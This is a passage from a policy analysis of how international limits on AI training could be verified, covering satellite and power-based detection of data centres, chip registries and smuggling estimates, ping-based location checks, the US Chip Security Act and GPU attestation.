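The 10-megawatt boundary relies heavily on one experiment. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable, because a program that could find 40 percent of them would still miss four in a row about 13 percent of the time.

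Clymer's result may also make larger sites seem easier to find than they are. Recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than searching a country for one, and Epoch AI worries that it could miss sites ten times as large as his boundary. But intelligence agencies have better images than the public and may have better methods.

### Hidden sites and missing chips

Energy use and heat are harder to detect when an operator deliberately hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They describe this range as very uncertain because there is little public research on the question.

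Another way to look for hidden computing is to count chips and trace where they went. Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from public sources, so this figure understates how many could be found. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers.

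Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because a million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Satellites are much better than sales records at ruling out a single hidden site of that size. Sales records are more useful against many smaller sites, which satellites may miss.

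### From megawatts to FLOP

Satellites and electricity records give a site's power in megawatts, but most proposed AI agreements limit training in FLOP. To compare them, one has to assume how long the chips run and how efficiently. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A site with 1,000 chips performs a tenth of that. Of the four proposed agreements with a ceiling on training, two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, a site would reach the ceilings after these times:

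| H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

Heat and power are good evidence for enforcing a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations. To reach it in 90 days, a developer would need about 320,000 H100s and 320 megawatts. By comparison, one of Google's large data centres in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

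However, a 1,000-chip site that looks from outside like a hotel's cooling plant could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets this low ceiling as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. The paper estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s could do that in about four months.

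Their draft also requires monitoring of any training run above 10²² FLOP, and it forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as a dozen American homes. No satellite would notice them, so Scher and colleagues rely mainly on tracking chips, compulsory reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers to enforce that limit. (Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, which is why the draft can tolerate them.)

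### A target that shrinks

A 10-kiloton explosion releases as much energy today as in 1958. Weapon designers wanted that energy, so they could not reduce it without giving up part of what they were testing. Seismologists could therefore spend decades improving their methods for detecting explosions of the same size. AI developers, by contrast, have to pay for energy, and they keep finding ways to get the same capability with less of it.

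Some of the savings come from better algorithms and training data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' computing per watt has also risen about 1.6-fold a year.

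Epoch AI's projection for the Nebraska site implies a similar rate. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts of power in the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44 kilowatts in two years, a factor of about 1.65 a year. A rule of thumb that equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts will soon be badly out of date for sites with new chips.

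If both trends continue, the power needed to train a model of fixed ability in a fixed time after t years is

P(t) = P(0) × 2^(−1.5t) × 1.6^(−t).

After two years, the power P needed for a training run has fallen by a factor of 8 × 2.56, or about 20. A run that needs 10 megawatts today would need about half a megawatt, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. A run that needs 100 megawatts today would need 10 in about 18 months. That drop would take a little over two years at the slowest rate in the range for algorithms and about one year at the fastest.

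These figures are rough, and the estimate for algorithms is getting old and may overstate what a small hidden project would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from changes that help most at large scale, so small models had progressed far more slowly. Even a much slower decline would be a problem for a permanent agreement.

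Falling prices for using AI do not measure this trend, because a company can spend heavily on training a large model and then use it to teach a smaller one that is cheap to run. Prices can then fall while training compute rises.

Physics sets a minimum energy for some steps in computing, but that minimum is too low to help a verifier. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. At 1 kilowatt per chip, an H100 site uses about 10⁻¹² joules per operation. An operation involves many bits, but engineers still have enormous room to improve efficiency.

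### Training spread over several sites

Developers can also divide a training run among several data centres. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, so they normally have to be close together and connected by very fast links. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges, which makes slower long-distance links sufficient.

In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, on computers on three continents. The model learned from about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per number per token, so the run used about

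6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

This is only about a sixteenth of the lowest proposed ceiling, but it shows that the chips need not be in the same building or even the same country. Scher and Thiergart concluded that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres.

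Ten groups of 1,000 chips can do much of the work of one group of 10,000. If each group has its own site, every site is small enough that its physical signs are hard to distinguish. A nuclear test cannot be divided this way, because a designer cannot learn how a 10-kiloton weapon behaves from ten one-kiloton explosions.

More sites give a verifier more chances of detection, just as repeated nuclear tests do. If it had an independent 5 percent chance of finding each of 100 small sites, it would almost certainly find at least one. But whatever makes one building look ordinary probably disguises the others too, so the real odds could be much lower. Finding one site may not stop the training either. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that with some methods, training can continue without interruption after a whole group of chips is lost, and recommends coordinated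 inspections.

It also argues that financial investigators are well placed to uncover distributed training. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit, and auditors could look for purchases of computing equipment split similarly. It says that no single one of these methods is likely to defeat a determined government.

### Telling training from permitted work

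Most proposed agreements would let companies keep running finished models, so once a verifier knows about a site, it has to tell training from inference without seeing valuable code. Researchers have tried to do this with power measurements taken at the chip, at its supply cable and where electricity enters the building.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to distinguish AI training from other work. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other runs as training. On the hardest disguised or unfamiliar work, its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method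 depends on hardware that stops the operator from altering them.

A sensor outside the chip avoids that dependence. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to measure its current ten million times a second. The recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Given five seconds of recording, a program could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's internal numbers. The power dips because moving data to and from memory limits the speed of that step. Disguising the training made it harder to recognise in some tests, but typically slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

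Both methods need examples of forbidden work to learn from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. This method caught at least 99.9 percent of five-second samples of training on one H200, and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of text-generation samples and 0.1 percent of idle samples. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds.

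But the recordings of permitted work have to be complete and genuine. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm almost constantly on an idle chip, so a verifier would at least know something was wrong. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous because the monitor could miss training while appearing to work normally.

Scaling from one chip to a data centre is also difficult. The monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, and a sensible system would check whether many chips looked suspicious together, but nobody has yet shown how well that works.

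A single meter for the whole building is easier to install and guard, and in one respect its signal is better. The power use of all the chips in a large training run rises and falls together once a second, so 10,000 chips produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one chip's. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so their total is only about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) as large as one chip's. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a method borrowed from submarine tracking to follow this rhythm even when it gradually speeds up or slows down.

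In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator was not trying to hide them, with false alarms in 1 percent of the periods without training. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Ordinary electricity records, which usually give one figure for every 15 minutes or hour, cannot show the rhythm.

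With a 1 percent error rate for each five-minute period, an innocent site would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the evidence from successive periods cut this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Deliberate evasion could keep some training runs hidden for a whole day, but the most effective method nearly doubled the compute they needed.

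The main weakness is that all the data came from a computer model, because power records from large data centres are mostly confidential. The model's description of inference has especially little support from real measurements. The method detects repeating schedules, which some permitted work, such as answering questions in large batches, could also produce. A verifier would still have to work out what caused the schedule.

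### Measuring how much computing took place

A compute threshold depends on the amount of computing as well as its type. The energy used per operation varies with the values the chip is handling and how many digits it uses to store them, so a verifier can't calculate the number of operations by dividing the total on the meter by a fixed figure. On Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation in one common number format, and as little as about 0.51 in a shorter format.

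Suppose an operator declares N operations. Leaving aside uncertainty about the power used for anything else, the energy reading cannot exclude

(2.19 − 1.10) × N ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.1N

further operations. The chip also needs time to carry them out, which lowers the limit. With both constraints and the uncertainty about other power, a trusted meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the chip could have done in the declared format. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because the chip handles the shorter format twice as fast.) This is a worst case that no real program may reach. In an experiment, though, Kimpson and colleagues fitted in hidden work equal to 41 percent of capacity without raising the total energy.

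They could reduce the limit to 5.9 percent only by assuming that the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware, knows how fast the original chip ran, and can rule out hidden computing that uses unusually little energy. Nobody yet has a reliable way to observe that speed from outside.

Power measurements are therefore better for detecting training than for determining how much is happening. This matters for any agreement that permits training below a threshold, because a permitted small run and a forbidden large one may produce the same kind of rhythm in power use, and total energy does not reliably distinguish them.

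### Why a search may still succeed

Optimists can point out that the largest AI projects are growing despite these savings. The Nebraska site's power is due to rise by two-thirds in two years even though its chips are becoming more efficient. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* calls data centres costly to conceal. A government that wanted to match the leading companies in secret would have to build on a similar scale, and sites of hundreds of megawatts are easy to find by satellite.

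How much monitoring energy and heat helps depends on what the agreement allows. If leading projects can keep growing under supervision, a secret rival must also grow to keep up, which makes it easier to detect. If the agreement bans large training runs everywhere, a cheater can gain an advantage by only slightly exceeding the limit, and each year it can do more with the same power. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as training. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question how much such restrictions would slow the decline in compute requirements.

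People can also reveal what sensors miss. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, equipment suppliers and engineers, any of whom might disclose it. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records and open sources to choose suspicious sites, then sending inspectors. At declared sites, inspectors could compare the building with its plans to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. These methods fail for different reasons than satellites do, so using them together makes detection more likely.

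But small sites employ fewer people and buy less equipment, so human sources are scarcer at about the size where the physical signs become hard to detect. Human sources can also be slow. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for well over a decade before a senior scientist defected, while a forbidden training run may take 90 days.

Verifiers may not have to search for hidden chips indefinitely. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if every new AI chip goes straight to a monitored site, the only chips left to find are those bought before the agreement began. Those chips will wear out, although better algorithms will let their owners do more with them in the meantime.

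## Can AI chips be located after they are sold?

A hidden data centre can look like a hotel or a warehouse, but its chips still have to come from a factory, and nobody can copy them. One unprotected copy of a film is enough to supply everyone on the darknet, whereas a smuggler who needs a thousand more AI chips has to get them from somebody who has them. Chip tracking therefore avoids the problem that did the most damage to copy protection. It still has the problem of possession, because any device in a chip that reports its position is in the hands of the person being monitored.

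### Following chips from the factory

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that only a handful of companies design and manufacture the most advanced AI chips. A verifier could therefore start by counting chips as they leave a few factories, instead of searching millions of buildings. It would keep a registry of each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location, and update the entry whenever the chip was resold or moved. Mobile-phone networks already do something similar. Each phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is listed as stolen.

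Inspectors could check the registry without looking at every chip. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 registered chips and its owner has secretly sold 1,000 of them. An inspector picks 50 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 50 are there is about

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

so the inspector will almost certainly find that some are missing. If the owner has sold only 100, the same check catches the sale about 39 percent of the time, and the inspector needs a sample of about 300 to reach 95 percent. An owner might put the right labels on broken chips, so it is safer to make each chip prove its identity electronically than to read its label.

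A registry has gaps that inspectors cannot fill. Chinese factories also make AI chips, so a registry that begins with American designs could support export controls, but it could support a worldwide agreement only if China added its own production. Armed forces are unlikely to show inspectors the chips in their weapons, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for such AI devices. A registry also omits chips sold before it began, unless their owners report them.

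### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Enforcement is hard partly because most of these chips never pass through the United States. Factories abroad make them, and a chip may go to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling.

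CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, so subtracting one from the other would not give a reliable figure for 2025.

American indictments and investigative journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers add these up to get a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have built statistical models to estimate the rest, which requires an assumption about how much smuggling remains undiscovered. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips (an invented figure), the total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden and a million if 90 percent is.

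One large case can also change the minimum considerably. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* refers to a smuggling ring with $2.5 billion in sales, enough to buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips at the prices implied by the 2024 estimate. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a smaller case in which more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

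The larger estimate is about 2 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, but 450,000 chips as fast as an H100 could together perform 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the proposed ceilings on training, in about 64 days at 40 percent of peak speed. Smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so this calculation shows how much computing power is missing from the records, not that anyone has assembled it.

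American officials have secretly put location trackers in some shipments that they think smugglers are likely to divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers are an odd case for the possession explanation because the smuggler has the instrument without knowing it, so the verifier relies on secrecy instead of distance. Now that the practice has been reported, any careful smuggler can search the boxes for trackers. Even an undiscovered tracker shows only where a shipment went, and someone can move the chips again after unpacking them.

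### Measuring distance with a delay

GPS looks like the obvious way to locate chips, but it needs satellite signals that may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS puts the cost of equipment to fake them at about $200. Internet addresses and nearby wireless networks are also easy to falsify. Most proposals therefore use ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

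1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and sends the signed reply.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

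The random number stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance. If a signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = v × t ÷ 2.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the sender. It may be much closer, because cables take indirect routes, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each millisecond these add raises the maximum distance by 100 kilometres.

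Suppose the server is in Tokyo, about 1,100 kilometres from the nearest part of China. A reply in 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres if the signal travels by fibre, which just rules China out. But radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an owner with a private radio link could keep the chip up to 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in a Tokyo data centre might reply in 2 milliseconds, which would put it within 200 kilometres by fibre or 300 by radio, too close to be in China.

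The verifier therefore needs servers close to the chips, especially near the border of a country where the chips are not allowed. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a chip's reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out that the chip is in China. Using several servers in different directions narrows the area further. IAPS puts the method's accuracy at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the circumstances, and CAIS Action Fund expects about 50 miles (80 kilometres). This is much less precise than GPS but often enough to identify the country.

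The time a chip takes to reply to a signal limits how far away it can be, much as seismologists turn travel times into distances. A smuggler can't make light travel faster, just as a weapon designer can't speed up a seismic wave, but a chip's owner can delay the reply. A longer delay only enlarges the area where the chip could be, so it doesn't help to disguise a chip in Shanghai as one in Tokyo. It does make it harder for a verifier to find a chip without knowing where to look. IAPS treats that as a separate problem with several unresolved issues, but thinks the method is nearly ready to be used to rule out that a chip is in a restricted country.

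Some versions of the method estimate distance from the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than light in a straight fibre. An owner could rent dark fibre (cable that carries no other traffic) to answer faster than the verifier expects, making the chip appear closer than it is. Using the physical speed limit instead prevents this, but leaves a larger area where the chip could be.

### The key has to be where the chip is

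Suppose a smuggler has a chip in Shanghai but wants the server to place it in Tokyo. Forwarding the messages through a computer in Tokyo does not work, because sending the random number about 1,760 kilometres to Shanghai and bringing back the signature adds more than 17 milliseconds by fibre. But if the smuggler copies the private key out of the chip, the computer in Tokyo can sign the number itself and return a valid signature in 2 milliseconds while the chip keeps running in Shanghai.

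The delay shows where the key is, because the signal cannot travel faster than light, but the verifier has to rely on the chip's security to keep the key on the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider this a weakness in current proposals, because someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. They suggest recognising a chip by its hardware fingerprint instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy. It is not yet known whether this would work for millions of chips, or against an owner who tries to imitate a fingerprint.

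Chips with separate keys have an advantage over DVD players, where one extracted secret exposed films everywhere. A smuggler with 10,000 chips must extract 10,000 keys, which is impractical if each one takes a laboratory a week. But if a flaw lets a program read the key, the smuggler can repeat the attack on every chip in an afternoon.

### What a silent chip tells investigators

Smugglers can avoid a location check more easily than they can forge a response to it, by keeping the chip off the internet or leaving out the software that replies. Location verification will therefore rarely show that a smuggled chip is in Shenzhen, for example. It can confirm the locations of chips held by honest owners, which leaves a shorter list of chips that are unaccounted for.

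That could still help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS has very few staff, and Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that it has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas.

Some invented figures show how much a list of silent chips might help. Let there be 3 million exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 5 percent, or 150,000. All of these stay silent. So do 2 percent of the others, or 57,000, because they are broken, in storage or on isolated networks. The share of silent chips that are smuggled is

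150,000 ÷ (150,000 + 57,000) ≈ 72 percent,

compared with 5 percent for a chip picked at random. If smugglers had taken only 0.5 percent of the chips, the share would be about 20 percent, and investigators would spend most of their time on innocent owners.

A missing signal from a chip is suspicious, but a verifier can notice it only with a registry of which signals to expect. Test-ban verifiers don't have this problem, because when seismometers record nothing, the usual explanation is that nobody set off an explosion.

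When a chip doesn't respond, investigators also find its last known buyer more often than they find the chip. BIS cannot send inspectors anywhere it likes in China, but it can question the buyer and stop further sales. This could seriously hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but not a front company set up for a single order.

### The CSET comparison

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough assessment of these methods so far. It covers five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and methods based on the networks a chip connects to.

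They then judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

They compared the two that qualified by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect in each scenario. According to Tavenner's interview, physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Running so many scenarios protects the comparison against a wrong guess about a price or a smuggling rate, but less so against an error in the model that all the scenarios share.

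CSET is nevertheless cautious about pings. It calls the shortcomings of location verification significant and thinks they have received too little attention. It expects the system to give investigators leads and to make smugglers spend money on getting around it. Feldgoise said that this expense might deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The study also recommends following up the leads with physical inspections, since a late or missing reply doesn't prove a crime.

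Assessments of the cost differ somewhat. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS figure is more plausible for a limited trial than for a network covering every exported chip, with paid staff to investigate those that don't respond.

CSET also recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a reseller could lose track of a chip and nobody would have to explain. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a company that checks its own customers has a conflict of interest. CAIS Action Fund, by contrast, says company control would protect privacy, since the government would hear only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But it also quotes David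 Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable, which is a reason to prefer CSET's arrangement.

Even a perfect location check would miss some of the uses that export controls are meant to prevent. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's location would be the same in both cases. Unlike a smuggler, a customer who rents the chip over the internet doesn't have to move it.

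### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that would require such checks has changed a good deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original version, which would have required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

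The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Rep. Bill Huizenga's version of the chip security bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to his office's *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the bill new urgency.

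*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that goes abroad, within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with techniques that are already feasible. The department chooses the mechanism, which can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and pings are one of several options. Operators whose data centres have no internet connection could instead use on-site audits or have an American-headquartered company certify that it keeps secure control of the chips.

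Rehman, who is not a lawyer, notes that the bill describes the audits as "periodic". Predictable inspection dates give the owner time to borrow replacements for missing chips or hide extra ones, so the sampling calculation above holds only if inspectors arrive at short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. At the average rate implied by the estimate for 2024 and 2025, smugglers would move about 225,000 more chips in that time. But Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also allows about a year for the methods governments could adopt soonest.

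The bill's supporters have tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 28 June 2026 Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment that would start an official assessment of possible mechanisms as soon as the bill became law. The assessment would look for ways to tell whether someone had diverted a chip or illegally "accessed" it, a term that could cover the rented chip in Singapore. By mid-July the Senate's defence bill was expected to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

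On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed. Faisal (2026) wrote the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders might release the text of the whole package within the week. Both houses still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, so no American law yet requires anyone to verify a chip's location.

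The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

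Foster is an interested party, but other evidence supports him. CAIS Action Fund quotes an earlier Nvidia statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100 chips. This answers the objection that nobody can build it, but no prototype can show whether it would work across millions of chips with owners trying to cheat. CSET proposes letting companies try different methods for a test period before BIS makes any of them compulsory, which seems a reasonable response to the objection that the technology is untested.

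### How much of the Clipper comparison holds

Nvidia published its case against built-in controls in August 2025. It said that hospital scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars rely on its processors, and that anyone who found a hidden off switch could attack all of them. It compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cited the Clipper chip as proof that built-in controls weaken security and trust.

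The argument is against kill switches, and Nvidia made an exception for optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. CAIS Action Fund relied on that exception in its reply, which said that ping software would report a chip's approximate region but could not read data, detect what the chip was computing, slow the chip down, or disable it.

The comparison with Clipper fails on the danger of stored keys, because a location server needs only public keys. A thief who copied Clipper's secret keys could have listened to private calls, but one who stole a location server's keys could not read anything or impersonate a chip. The thief might learn where thousands of valuable chips are, which is a real but much smaller loss.

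R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* objects that the bill would create an attack surface, meaning more places where an intruder might get in. Any added software does this. CAIS Action Fund answers that pings would use the secure channels Nvidia's chips already use to report their configuration. The new program adds little risk if it only signs random numbers, but R Street's concern would be more justified if the program had wider powers over the chip.

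The comparison with Clipper works better for owners' control over the device. A smuggler can experiment on an AI chip, as Matt Blaze did on Clipper hardware, to look for a way to falsify its location while keeping its computing power. Clipper would not decrypt without a valid law enforcement access field, whereas a chip with ping software would keep working even if it didn't respond to pings. CAIS Action Fund stresses that the owner would control the software. Giving owners more freedom to switch off the reports makes the software less like a backdoor, but it also makes the verifier more dependent on outside penalties.

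Nvidia also has some reason to fear that a location check would lead to further controls on its chips. IAPS, which supports location verification, lists "region locking" among the actions regulators might take, which would disable a chip if they could not verify its location. It also mentions limiting the speed at which chips exchange data. CAIS Action Fund relies on the bill's ban on kill switches, but the clause it quotes is weaker than a ban. The clause only bars anyone from construing the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. A company could still add such a mechanism, and a later Congress could still require one.

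Foreign buyers may distrust American chips that report their location, much as customers distrusted the Clipper chip. On 31 July 2025, before any law required chips to report their location, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Distrust can reduce sales even if the accusation is false, though buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than Clipper's customers had. CAIS Action Fund expects location verification to increase exports, because the American government could allow sales to countries it now regards as smuggling risks.

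Nvidia has since weakened its own argument from the precedent. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that could indicate which country a customer's chips were in. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States would have to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. The requirement is imposed by contract, and the check does not disable anything. The requirement applies to companies that Nvidia can identify, so it may miss a front company that buys through two resellers.

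## Can a chip in its owner's hands report truthfully on its work?

Even if every chip in a data centre is where the registry lists it, an inspector who visits learns almost nothing about whether the work on those chips is permitted. A nuclear inspector can wipe a surface in an enrichment plant and send the dust to a laboratory, but a forbidden computation leaves no such residue to test. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Inspectors can use power readings such as Kimpson's to distinguish training from serving customers, but not to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one of the same kind.

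The inspector therefore needs a record of what the chips did. The chips execute every instruction and could in principle supply that record, but they belong to the party under suspicion.

### How attestation works

Nvidia's H100 can already produce a signed report about itself. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it does so:

1. During manufacture, each chip receives its own secret key, burned permanently into the hardware. Nvidia signs a certificate saying that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
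2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that operates it. It also measures the firmware by calculating a hash, a short number that comes out differently if anyone changes even one character.
3. The chip combines its secret with some of these measurements to make an attestation key, and signs a report with it. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting.
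4. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a dishonest computer could supply a false one, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for that version and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

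As in a location check, the verifier normally also sends a fresh random number, so an old report will not do.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started up with approved firmware and settings. It does not cover the AI program, but the main processor that feeds the chip can produce a similar report on the software it loaded. Both reports describe the machine at launch, and a general-purpose computer with approved software can then do many different things.

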